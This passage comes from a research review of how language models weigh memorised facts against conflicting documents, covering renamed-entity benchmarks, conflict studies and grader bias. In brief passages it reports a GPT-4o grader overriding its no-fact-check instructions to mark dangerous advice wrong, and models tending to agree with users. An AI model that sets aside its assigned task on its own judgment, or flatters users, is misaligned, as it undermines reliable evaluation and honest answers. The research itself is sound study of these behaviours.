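Seven models took the full series of tests. Accuracy fell for all of them as the share of replaced entities rose, but for six it was lowest when between 50% and 80% were replaced, then recovered slightly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.67% to 91.88% with 80% replaced, then rose to 92.30% with all of them replaced.

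Context-memory conflict would produce such a recovery, but this one is only 0.42 to 0.87 points in the six models, and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's accuracy moved by just 0.07. Tighidet and colleagues caution that these figures don't establish statistical significance or a cause. Claude's recovery is about a ninth of the preceding fall, so conflict, if it contributes at all, adds little to the loss that remains when every entity is new.

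### Are the names or the numbers responsible?

Full replacement changes names and numbers together. To separate their effects, MemoReason tested three models on documents with only the names changed or only the numbers and dates changed. It used the 400 invariant questions, including the extractive ones, so that the correct answers stayed the same in every version.

| Model | Original accuracy | Names changed | Numbers and dates changed | Everything changed |
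| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 58.3% | −3.8 | −0.6 | −4.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 74.5% | −1.3 | −0.8 | −2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 86.5% | −1.7 | −4.5 | −4.0 |

Replacing the names significantly reduced the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, and replacing the numbers significantly reduced the accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Neither change alone had a detectable effect on OLMo-3-7B-Think. The other small differences may also be real, since a test of this size could easily miss a drop of one or two points.

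The largest losses, however, are on variant questions. The paper doesn't give accuracy on these questions when only the numbers and dates have changed, but it does report the number of wrong answers, which is enough to calculate the error rates. There are 300 reasoning questions with variant answers and ten altered versions of each, so each model gives 3,000 answers.

| Wrong answers, variant reasoning questions | Original documents | Numbers and dates changed | Everything changed |
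| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.0% | 10.2% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.3% | 27.5% | 24.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 25.0% | 28.5% | 33.1% |

Nearly all of Claude's loss appears while the document still has its familiar names. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B did worse with the familiar names than without them, as expected if remembered dates interfere with the new ones. Only OLMo-3-7B-Think lost much more when the names changed too. "Familiarity" is therefore a somewhat misleading label for the strongest model's loss, at least if it suggests that the model had trouble with unfamiliar names.

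The changed numbers could cause errors unrelated to memory. Real documents contain many round figures, and the replacements may be harder to calculate with. An altered document could also contradict itself if the annotators missed a rule, and the "correct" answer might then no longer be the only reasonable one.

### Longer reasoning, random sampling and common names

More reasoning made models more accurate but didn't remove the gap. GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for how long it reasons.

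| Reasoning effort | Original | Renamed | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 90.75% | 87.65% | 3.10 |
| Medium | 94.25% | 89.90% | 4.35 |
| High | 92.67% | 88.31% | 4.36 |

The differences between the three gaps are not statistically significant, so the table doesn't show that longer reasoning widens the gap. Accuracy was highest at medium effort in both versions. The main experiment used low effort for both GPT-OSS models.

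The results are similar for the two OLMo models, OLMo-3-7B-Think, which writes out a chain of thought, and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which doesn't. On reasoning questions, the Think model scored 15.0 points higher than the Instruct model with the original documents and 12.6 points higher with the renamed ones. The two models were trained separately, so the chain of thought may not be the only cause of the difference.

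In the main tests, a model always produced its most probable next word. Tighidet and colleagues repeated the comparison for two models at higher temperatures, which make word choice more random. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's gap was 3.2 points without randomness and 3.5 at the highest temperature they tried. Qwen3.5-27B's gap stayed at 2.9 points.

The last test was whether replacing very common names lowers accuracy more than replacing rarer ones, as it should if a model reasons better about things it has often read about. The team counted how often each document's names occur in the training data of OLMo-3-7B-Think and compared the average with the document's drop in accuracy. The correlation was −0.10, which is weakly in the opposite direction to the prediction and indistinguishable from zero.

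This is weak evidence against the familiarity explanation. The team picked famous subjects, so there may have been few documents with rare names to compare. A single common name, such as "United States", can also dominate an average count, though its frequency is a poor measure of how well the model knows the main subject.

### What a low shortcut rate leaves open

Tighidet and colleagues conclude from shortcut rates of 1.0% to 3.2% that direct copying of stored answers is not the main way models fail on renamed documents. Recall could still produce much of the gap between original and renamed documents, because it may help models with the originals, where a recalled answer counts as correct and the shortcut rate isn't measured.

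Suppose a model can answer 90 of 100 questions by reading and 5 of the other 10 from memory. It scores 95 on the original documents. It scores 90 on the renamed ones, because the invented names don't trigger recall, and its ten mistakes are ordinary misreadings. The shortcut rate is therefore zero, even though the entire 5-point gap comes from recall.

Changing only the numbers and dates is a better test, because the familiar names can still prompt the stored answer. In the example, five of the model's ten mistakes would now be old answers, a shortcut rate of 50%. The measured rates for four models were between 2.0% and 3.2%.

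Those figures understate the share of mistakes that match the original answer. Tighidet and colleagues calculate the rate for each question and then average over all questions, counting a question as zero if the model never got it wrong. A strong model answers many questions correctly in all ten versions, and these zeros lower its average. The rates for fully renamed documents seem to be calculated the same way. Six models made between 41 and 80 mistakes each and have an extractive rate of exactly 1.0%, which can't be the share of their mistakes that match, because even one match among 80 mistakes would be 1.25%.

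The published numbers set an upper limit on the share of mistakes that repeat the original answer. If all the matches fell on questions that the model got wrong in all ten versions, original answers would make up about 19% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's mistakes on fully renamed reasoning questions, and about 28% when only the numbers and dates changed. The true shares are probably much lower. If recall of complete answers explained Claude's whole loss, the second figure should be around 70%. Some of the questions ask for a name, which this version leaves unchanged, so a wrong answer to those can never match the original. Even so, recall of complete answers seems unlikely to account for most of the gap.

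*TwinLab-Bench* (2026) applies the same logic to AI agents that run experiments in simulated laboratories based on public records. It changed the hidden truth about a laboratory but kept the agent's briefing word for word, so any cue for recalling the published result remained. The agent's conclusion followed the new truth in 8 of the 10 cases that could be judged, and the agent did not mention the original study in any run.

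A model can also combine a remembered fact with one from the text. Suppose the Apollo document has only its dates changed, so that the program begins in 1957 and the first crewed flight is in 1965. A model that reads 1965 correctly but remembers 1961 as the starting year will answer that the two are 4 years apart. The correct answer is now 8 and the original answer is 7. Memory caused the error, but the shortcut rate doesn't count it because 4 doesn't match the original answer. Tighidet and colleagues allow for this possibility. It would fit the results for Claude, whose errors more than tripled when the dates and numbers changed but rarely matched the original answers.

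Recall and reasoning can also happen together, which the strong hypothesis leaves out. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues trained models on addition and two-step questions about relations, with some wrong answers in the training data. The models memorised the wrong answers but still computed the intermediate results when producing them.

The results on the invariant questions are harder to interpret. If unfamiliar documents simply made all reasoning harder, accuracy should have fallen about as much on these questions as on the variant ones. It fell 2.1 points on average, compared with 7.2 for the variant questions. The invariant questions were at least as hard on the original documents, where OLMo-3-7B-Think got 74.5% of them right and about 80% of the variant ones, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored about 86% on both.

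So the loss depends partly on whether the answer itself changes. Memory may help most with specific facts, such as a date or a casualty figure, while a comparison like "Did the flight come before the landing?" has to be worked out from the text anyway. Or unfamiliar names may be harder to pick out and repeat, which would involve no recall. The arithmetic questions are evidence against this second explanation being complete. Their answers are numbers, and 8 is as familiar as 7, yet accuracy fell by 4.9 points on average when the answer changed and by only 0.6 when it didn't.

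That contrast makes it more likely that memory plays some role, but awkward replacement numbers could also produce it. An arithmetic answer that stays the same when every number is replaced probably depends on something like a count or a fixed interval, which awkward numbers would hardly affect. Replacing round numbers with other round numbers would help distinguish the two explanations.

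## Why some studies find models stubborn and others find them compliant

The models in MemoReason seldom repeated a remembered answer when the document gave a different one. Studies designed to provoke that mistake disagree about how common it is. The models that Longpre and colleagues tested in 2021 often gave the original answer even after the researchers had replaced it in the text. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie et al., 2023) reported that, on simple factual questions, ChatGPT and seven other models nearly always accepted a document that contradicted their memory, as long as it was well written.

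Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, reports that models ignored the document about 47% of the time in Longpre and colleagues' 2021 study and followed it about 96% of the time in Xie and colleagues' 2023 study. But Longpre and colleagues don't report a 47% rate of ignoring the document. The closest figure in their paper is 47.5%, the share of invented answers in a small hand-checked sample. The 96% probably comes from ChatGPT's memorization ratio of 3.7%, which Xie and colleagues measured with two opposing documents instead of one. The two studies do disagree, but these figures don't show by how much.

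### Writing a case against the model's own belief

Xie and colleagues began by asking each model questions closed-book, which Longpre and colleagues had not done before editing their passages. Xie's team then had the model write a short background passage supporting each answer. Most of the questions came from PopQA, a set of about 14,000 simple questions built from Wikidata, such as who produced a certain film. The team discarded a question if the model answered that it didn't know, but kept it if the answer was wrong, since a model's weights store false information too.

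They then picked a rival answer and had ChatGPT write a passage arguing for it. For a question about the capital of the Kingdom of France, the rival answer was Néma, a town in Mauritania. ChatGPT wrote that Néma has the royal palace and that the French government's website lists it as the capital.

Two checks removed weak items. A separate model, trained to judge whether one text supports another, confirmed that each passage backed its answer. The team also showed each model its own background passage and asked the question again. If the answer changed, they concluded that the belief wasn't firm and dropped the item. On PopQA, the answer changed in 3.9% of cases for GPT-4 and 16.6% for Vicuna-33B, an open model.

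For comparison, the researchers also made crude swaps in the models' own background passages. When one passage was edited to read "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument," ChatGPT still gave Washington D.C. as the capital. Models often kept to their memory with passages like this, the larger ones more than the smaller ones. With the specially written passages, the models mostly gave the rival answer. When two specially written passages were the only evidence, the memorization ratio on PopQA was between 1.7% and 15.8% for the eight models.

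Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to coherence, because a swap leaves clues, such as the Washington Monument, that still point to the original answer. This is plausible, but unlike the swapped passages, the written ones also contain reasons, appeals to authority and repetitions of the rival answer.

Some of the written passages were also true. When a model's closed-book answer was wrong, the team wrote the opposing passage to support the correct answer. For example, one model answered that Martin Ransohoff produced the film *The Cardinal*, and the opposing passage named the actual producer, Otto Preminger. Before any filtering, GPT-4 answered 48.7% of the PopQA questions wrong and Llama2-7B 75.9%, so a good part of the compliance in this experiment may consist of models replacing wrong answers with correct ones.

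Fouilhé and colleagues tested coherence more cleanly by presenting the same false facts in two forms, as a single sentence and as a fluent passage of about 120 tokens. All 31 of their models followed the text more often with the passage, by 1 to 57 points (median 19). Length alone doesn't explain the increase. When the team put unrelated text about plant cells between the false sentence and the question, Pythia-2.8B followed the false sentence 93% of the time, up from 29%, but many other models followed it less often, by up to 38.8 points. Repetition could explain part of the increase, because a passage that argues for a claim will usually repeat it, and stating the false sentence twice made every Pythia model follow it 85% to 97% of the time.

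### One document on each side

Xie and colleagues also gave the models a mix of documents, some supporting the model's closed-book answer and others supporting the rival answer. The table shows memorization ratios on PopQA for five of the eight models.

| Model | 0 for, 2 against | 1 for, 2 against | 1 for, 1 against | 2 for, 2 against | 2 for, 1 against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 30.0% | 43.0% | 63.3% | 86.2% |
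| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 75.4% | 91.0% |
| PaLM 2 | 15.8% | 15.8% | 56.8% | 53.9% | 69.9% |
| Llama2-70B | 3.0% | 21.6% | 58.4% | 62.9% | 72.9% |
| Vicuna-33B | 4.6% | 49.5% | 51.7% | 75.7% | 87.7% |

Xie and colleagues call this a strong confirmation bias, a name that fits some of their results better than others. With one document on each side, the eight models' ratios ranged from 43.0% to 65.4%, and ChatGPT leaned slightly towards the rival answer. With two documents on each side, all eight ratios were above 50%. GPT-4 was evenly split even when the documents were two to one against its remembered answer.

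In some models, the order of the documents mattered more than this preference. Llama2-7B had a ratio of 33.3% when the supporting document came first and 82.8% when it came second, so its answers mostly followed the last document. The order had little effect on GPT-4.

The best evidence of bias comes from a small additional test on ChatGPT, in which removing a document's argument mattered much only when the document contradicted the model's own answer. When the team cut the opposing document down to just its answer, ChatGPT chose that answer 18.8% of the time, compared with 56.7% when both documents were complete. Cutting down the supporting document made almost no difference, with ChatGPT choosing its own answer 43.9% of the time instead of 42.7%.

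### ClashEval: the size of the error and the model's confidence

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how wrong a document was and how sure a model was of its own answer. They used GPT-4o to write 1,294 questions from real pages about drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, and the years, names and places in Wikipedia articles. Then they changed the answer in each page by different amounts, multiplying quantities by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moving years by up to a century. They changed names to three different degrees, so Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

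Unlike Xie and colleagues, they reported separately what happened when the document was wrong and the model's closed-book answer was right, and the reverse.

| Model | Document wrong: follows it | Document wrong: keeps own answer | Document right: follows it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
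| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% |

All six models followed correct documents much more often than false ones. A study that uses both kinds, as the PopQA test did, will therefore find more compliance than one that uses only false documents.

The models were less likely to accept a document's value the further it was from the truth, and the more confident they had been in their answer without the document. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability a model gave to the tokens of that answer, which they could do for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. For every 10 points of additional confidence, the rate of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the topic.

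A simple remedy is to compare the model's confidence in its closed-book answer with its confidence in the answer it gives after reading the document. Each confidence is ranked on its own scale, and the answer with the higher rank is kept. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% on questions where at least one of the two sources was right, but it also made the model reject correct documents more often.

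ClashEval and the study by Xie and colleagues both tested older models, so the rates they report are probably out of date. Xie's team used versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 from March 2023, and the newest model in ClashEval is GPT-4o, from 2024. The experiments still show that leftover clues, competing documents, the size of the error, and the model's confidence can change the result.

### One false sentence before and after the model has answered

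In May 2026 Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, proposed that the earlier studies disagree because they put models in three different situations. A model that sees only a document should follow it if the document is coherent. If the model's own answer is also under consideration, the outcome should depend on how well the model knows the fact. If the task names the source to use, the model should use that source.

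The paper's experiment never varies coherence, so that part of the scheme rests on the earlier studies. The paper also lists four contradictions that the scheme would resolve, but one of them may not exist. It contrasts a 2024 paper by Augenstein and colleagues with the one by Xie and colleagues, but its reference for the Augenstein paper has the Xie paper's preprint number, and the findings it attributes to the Augenstein paper are Xie's.

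The experiment itself is more informative, partly because it covers newer models. It uses 450 PopQA questions, 150 each about obscure, moderately popular and famous subjects, with popularity measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. For each question, a program drew a false answer of the same kind and put it in a one-sentence "document", such as a sentence naming the wrong director of a film.

The models received this sentence in three settings. In the first, it simply came before the question. In the second, the message began by restating the model's closed-book answer ("You said ..."). In the third, the question and the model's own reply appeared as an earlier exchange, and a new message followed with the words "New source disagrees", the false sentence and the question again. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

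| Model | Sentence alone | With a reminder | After its own reply | After its own reply, obscure subjects | After its own reply, famous subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |
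| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |

When given only the sentence, four of the five models followed it at least 96% of the time. The sentence contained no reasons, authorities or detail, so compliance can't require a persuasive passage. Perhaps it is enough that nothing in the text points back to the original answer, as a mention of the Washington Monument would. The rival answer that ChatGPT chose only 18.8% of the time was just as short, but it appeared alongside a full passage supporting the other answer.

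All the models followed the sentence less often when it came after their own reply, though Gemini barely changed. DeepSeek's rate fell to 53.4%, but it kept its own answer only about a fifth of the time, because about a quarter of its replies matched neither answer.

### What popularity does to the odds

The drop was larger for famous subjects, which a model has probably read about more often in training. Jeripity Venkata measured this with a regression, which estimated how the odds of following the sentence change with the logarithm of page views. For Claude the coefficient was −0.391. To turn it into odds:

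e^(−0.391) ≈ 0.68

The odds that the model follows the sentence fall by about 32% for each unit of log page views. With natural logarithms, which fit the percentages in the table, one unit means 2.7 times as many page views. Suppose Claude follows the sentence 95% of the time, or odds of 19 to 1, for a subject with 100 views a month. For a subject with 10,000 views, the odds would be about 3 to 1, or 76%.

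According to the paper's table, GPT-5.5 follows the document 71.0% of the time for famous subjects and 94.6% of the time for obscure ones. The paper's passage on safety mistakenly gives the 94.6% figure for famous facts. Even 71.0% is high enough to worry anyone who lets a model read unvetted pages.

Popularity may also be a proxy for whether the model's first answer was right. Closed-book accuracy was 39.6% for DeepSeek and 62.0% for GPT-5.5, the most accurate of the five models, so many of the first answers were wrong. The study counts replacing a wrong guess about an obscure film the same as replacing a well-learned fact, and the regression does not separate the two. In the setting with a reminder, Llama followed the false sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong closed-book and 56.6% of those it had got right. The other models showed no significant difference in that setting,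 but three of them followed the false sentence nearly always, which left little room for a difference.

### Absurd false answers

Random draws also produced some absurd false answers, as they had in the earlier swaps. In one document, the father of the American senator Rand Paul was Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE. In another, the director of *Breaking Bad* was someone who had died decades before the series was made.

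Jeripity Venkata calls this the distractor-plausibility confound, where "distractor" means the false answer. A model could reject the Assyrian king as Rand Paul's father without having memorized the real father's name, as long as it has learned that Paul is a modern politician. Models also learn more about famous subjects, which makes absurd claims about those subjects easier to detect. The effect of popularity could therefore come partly from this general knowledge rather than from a firmer memory of the answer.

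The problem became apparent because, even when Llama had not answered beforehand, it followed the sentence less often for famous subjects (72.0%) than for obscure ones (94.7%). Jeripity Venkata looked through the 60 questions on which Llama did not follow the sentence. In most of them, Llama had the right answer in memory, and in a minority, the dates made the false answer impossible. Without these 60 questions, the effect of popularity when Llama had answered beforehand was about half as strong but still statistically significant.

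This check can't show how much of the effect was due to absurdity. It removed both the absurd questions and those on which Llama had a strong, correct memory, so the effect would have shrunk whether or not absurdity contributed to it. Grading the false answers in advance, as Wu and colleagues did, would be a better test.

### Does an earlier answer bring memory into play?

Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop after the model's own reply to memory competing with the document. But this setting also adds the words "New source disagrees", which alert the model to a conflict, and no condition tests those words without the earlier reply. Even if the reply caused the whole drop, the model might be repeating its earlier answer without drawing on its memory of the fact.

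An experiment at Google DeepMind and University College London isolated the effect of a model seeing its own first answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then gave them advice from an invented second model, along with that model's supposed accuracy. The models could see their first answer in half of the conditions, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx". When the advice contradicted the first answer, Gemma 3 12B switched answers 39.2% of the time if it could see that answer and 85.0% if it couldn't.

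The effect disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model. They also repeated the test with 400 invented cities whose latitudes were all in the prompt. Gemma could not have remembered anything about these cities, but it still changed its answer about half as often when its own answer was visible (17.2% of the time) as when it was hidden (33.2%).

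An earlier answer can make a model resist new information even when memory of the facts plays no part. This effect probably explains some of the drop in the 2026 study. Memory may still explain why the drop was larger for famous subjects, since Kumaran and colleagues also found that Gemma changed its answer less often when its initial confidence was higher.

Other work suggests that a model's response to an earlier answer depends on whose words it takes that answer to be. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), models were much more likely to adopt a planted position on a moral question if the prompt presented it as their own past judgment, though this effect was weaker in newer models. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that a "yes" or "no" in the model's own earlier turn shifts its answer to a different question. Merely reminding a model of its earlier answer seems to have less effect.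 GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence about as often with "You said ..." as without it. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave two small open models false medical evidence along with the answers they had produced from memory. The models became slightly more uncertain but still tended to accept the evidence.

### How much one experiment can carry

The 2026 study has one author, one set of questions and one wording for each setting. PopQA is mostly about films, books and other creative works, so the results may not carry over to geography or science. The single wording is a greater concern. Fouilhé and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a false sentence about a country's capital. When they then asked for the capital in the form "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", the model never gave the one it remembered. When the prompt instead ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the model gave the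 remembered capital 95.0% of the time. These prompts were raw text without chat formatting, so assistants may be less sensitive to wording. Still, Claude's fall from 99.1% to 85.1% is small compared with the difference that wording made for Qwen3-14B.

The scoring is crude as well. A program searched each reply for the false answer and the model's own answer, ignoring words of fewer than six letters, so a reply of just "Nolan" would not count as naming Christopher Nolan. A reply that mentions both people to reject one of them is also hard to score this way. Using a language model as the judge isn't necessarily more reliable. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models turn true and false data into text and found that false data lowered the quality ratings by only 0.05 on a five-point scale. With a different model as judge, the drop was three to four times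 as large.

### Telling the model which source to use

The largest differences in the 2026 study came from the instructions. For 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata gave each model the false sentence and told it either to answer only from the document or to use its own knowledge and be aware that the document might contain errors.

When told to use only the document, the models followed it in essentially every case. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed the document in 6.1% (GPT-5.5) to 70.8% (DeepSeek) of cases, according to the paper. These percentages exclude replies that matched neither answer. The paper's results by popularity include those replies, so readers can use both sets of figures to work out how all 100 replies were divided.

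| Told to use its own knowledge | False answer | Own answer | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 77 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 61 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63 | 26 | 11 |

The main result holds up. The instruction nearly eliminated the false answer in GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini, but it did not reliably bring back the answer they had learned in training. The paper's figure of 92.4% for how often Claude gave the learned answer counts only the 66 replies that matched one of the two answers. Claude gave the learned answer in 61% of all its replies. In some of the others, it may have said it didn't know, which would be sensible for a question about an obscure film.

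Gemini followed the false sentence 96.0% of the time after giving its own answer, but only 6% of the time when told to rely on its own knowledge. Its compliance in the other settings was therefore a default that an instruction could override. The instruction worked only partly for Llama and DeepSeek, and it worked better on subjects they could answer well from memory. Llama still gave the false answer for 55.9% of the obscure subjects, compared with 27.3% of the famous ones.

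## When the task decides which source should win

In Jeripity Venkata's 2026 test, an instruction about which source to use changed the answers more than anything else. Most conflict studies count only the document's answer as correct. For example, *SI-FACT* (Fu, 2025) calls a response unfaithful if the model relies on its memory over the context, and trains models to avoid this. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2026) argues that this standard suits only some tasks. Copying a sentence from a page takes almost no outside knowledge, but a literature review has to combine new papers with what the reviewer already knows. The Johns Hopkins University team therefore kept the facts constant and varied the task.

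### Establishing a belief and contradicting it

The questions come from two datasets in which each question has at least two acceptable answers, each with a supporting passage. Sun and colleagues showed the model one answer at a time and asked, in several wordings, whether it was correct. They kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. Models tend to agree with whatever a user proposes, and the team acknowledges that this check reduces the effect of this tendency but doesn't eliminate it.

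The check left 7,250 questions for GPT-5.2 but only 177 for OLMo2-7B. Each model therefore has its own test set, and some of the differences between the models' results may come from the questions.

The model then reads one of three kinds of passage. Suppose the model's own answer is that ejected boulders caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. One passage gives the same cause, another gives a plausible alternative, the gravitational pull of Mars, and a third gives an implausible one, a dance party. The plausible contradictions come from the original datasets, and GPT-4o wrote the implausible ones. Two language models checked that each passage led to its intended answer, and human reviewers approved every item in a small sample.

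### One question in four forms

One question asks for the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai. The options are aerospace engineering, fishing, farming, and a group of professions that includes IT and medicine. The model's answer from memory is fishing, but the passage says that many residents work in those professions.

| Task | Instruction | Correct response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No knowledge | Copy the sentence that answers the question | The sentence about the professions |
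| Context only | Answer only from the passage | The professions |
| Memory only | Ignore the passage and answer from your own belief | Fishing |
| Both | Combine the passage with your own knowledge | Fishing and the professions |

A fifth task imitates retrieval by supplying two passages, one for each answer, and the model should report both.

The Kodimunai item isn't very good. One passage says that "many" residents work in the professions, which doesn't mean those are the most common jobs, and the passage that agrees with the model is just as vague about fishing. When the text leaves the answer open, answering from memory is hardly a serious mistake.

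### Accuracy by task and plausibility

Conflict made little difference when the model only had to copy a sentence. No model lost more than four points on that task, and several did better with implausible passages. The table shows accuracy on the context-only and memory-only tasks, where random guessing among the four options would score 25%.

| Model | Context only: agrees | Context only: plausible conflict | Context only: implausible conflict | Memory only: agrees | Memory only: plausible conflict | Memory only: implausible conflict |
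| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3% | 28.5% | 38.2% | 62.6% | 18.4% | 51.4% |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8% | 48.9% | 55.1% | 55.7% | 11.9% | 31.2% |
| OLMo2-13B | 25.9% | 16.0% | 4.8% | 57.5% | 31.6% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8% | 47.2% | 42.6% | 82.8% | 48.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4% | 70.2% | 41.6% | 76.7% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | not reported | not reported | not reported | 89.2% | 33.7% | 71.8% |

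GPT-5.2, from December 2025, is the newest model in the study. On the context-only task, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with agreeing ones. Qwen2.5-14B lost 45.8 points and Qwen2.5-7B lost 36.2, although Sun and colleagues describe GPT-5.2's gap as the largest. So the study doesn't show that the newest model has the most trouble setting its memory aside.

The wording of the instructions also affects the results. In a test with differently worded prompts, Mistral-7B did better on the context-only task with a plausible conflict (57.5) than with an agreeing passage (44.8), the reverse of the main result. The memory-only pattern held with every wording.

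On the memory-only task, plausible passages lowered scores far more than absurd ones. GPT-5.2 fell from 89.2% to 33.7%, although the instructions told it to ignore the passage. Answering from the passage violated the instructions but wasn't necessarily a factual error, because the datasets also accept the passage's answer. This may partly explain why GPT-5.5 resisted so much better in Jeripity Venkata's test, where the rival answers were false and sometimes absurd.

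The task that requires both sources has a scoring problem. Sun and colleagues score it with F1, which appears to count the options a model selects. If a model names one of two correct options and nothing else, its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/2:

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67

Qwen2.5-7B scored 61.5 out of 100 on this task with plausible conflicts, but it selected exactly the two correct options only 0.5% of the time. None of the five open models did so more than 2.1% of the time. With an agreeing passage, only one option is correct, so a model that always gives a single answer can score 100 there but at most about 67 under conflict. Much of the measured drop may therefore come from models giving only one answer. In the two-passage task, GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 with plausible conflicts and 66.6 with implausible ones, about what it would get by usually naming one answer.

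### Explanations and repetition

Sun and colleagues also tried to make the plausible passages more persuasive by having GPT-4o add an explanation of why each passage's answer was right, rather than asking the model being tested for a rationale. The Kodimunai passage, for instance, now says that better education and links to nearby cities have moved residents into professional jobs. In another version, the team repeated the original passage until it was about as long as the one with the explanation.

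An explanation makes the model more likely to give the passage's answer. That answer is correct on the context-only task, where Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 85.5%, but wrong on the memory-only task, where its accuracy fell from 25.7% to 4.1%. With explanations, all five open models did worse on the memory-only task, and four did better on the context-only task.

Some of the context-only gain may instead have come from GPT-4o repairing passages that didn't quite answer the question, because it had to write a passage that explained why the answer was correct. For example, the new Kodimunai text calls the professions "prevalent", which is closer to "most common" than the original "many".

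Repetition improved context-only answers and distracted models from their memory much less than explanations did. These results are milder than the claim in the paper's abstract that repetition also harms tasks that need memory. Repetition had a large effect when both passages were present. Among the errors on that task, the share in which the model gave only the contradicting passage's answer rose from 23.1% to 48.1% with repetition, but only to 23.2% with an explanation. Models seem more likely to give an answer that appears more often, which would help if the repeated passage is the one they should use.

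### When a model grades the answers

A language model that grades answers also has a context-only task. It must decide whether another model's reply matches the reference answer it is given, regardless of what it learned in training. Sun and colleagues switched to multiple-choice questions partly because they saw a model grader fail to do this.

In one case, the question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was "yes". The passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil, and the reply repeated this advice. GPT-4o marked the reply incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although its instructions were not to check facts. The example is a little awkward as evidence about memory, since GPT-4o objected to the treatment and didn't dispute the "yes".

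The team compared GPT-4o's grades on 50 replies with those of two people, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.90 between the two people and averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and each person. The team didn't report a separate figure for replies without a conflict, so the difference could have other causes.

*Judging Against the Reference* provides stronger evidence. It tested 13 graders, each of which marked the same replies against a true and a false reference answer. The table shows their accuracy on science questions when the false reference was a random entity of the same type.

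| Grader | True reference | False reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Half of the replies matched the reference, so a grader that rejected everything would score 50%. When the researchers used the grader's own wrong answer as the reference, the drop in accuracy nearly disappeared, which suggests that the conflict between the reference and the grader's memory caused it.

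Sun and colleagues suspect that stronger models may be worse graders, because GPT-5.2 lost so much accuracy on the memory-only task. But they didn't test GPT-5.2 as a grader, and GPT-5 lost at most three points on each of the four datasets in the other study. Older graders are harder to fix with prompts. Asking GPT-4o to reason first increased its drop on the science questions from 48.7 to 66.2 points, although reasoning helped when the false references were plausible.

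### What this means for invented worlds

A biased grader can create a gap between scores on real and invented names even when the model does equally well on both. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly with real names and 90 of 100 with invented ones. If the grader wrongly rejects 1% of the correct answers with real names and 4% of those with invented names, the scores are 89.1 and 86.4, a 2.7-point gap caused entirely by the grader.

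This may have happened in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, where models turned true, false and fictional data into sentences. The main grader, Kimi K3, scored sentences about fictional data 0.03 points lower on a five-point scale than sentences about true data. But on a sample that people had also graded, Kimi's scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points for true data and only 0.25 for fictional data. This 0.10-point difference is larger than the 0.03-point penalty, so the grader's uneven scoring could account for the whole penalty.

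The risk is probably greatest for false facts about real subjects, because a grader has no memorised facts about an invented person. The risk also depends on the grader's task. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026), Llama-3-8B sorts replies by whether they support the memorised answer, the one in the context, or neither. This task doesn't require it to mark a false answer as correct, but a small model can still misclassify a reply.

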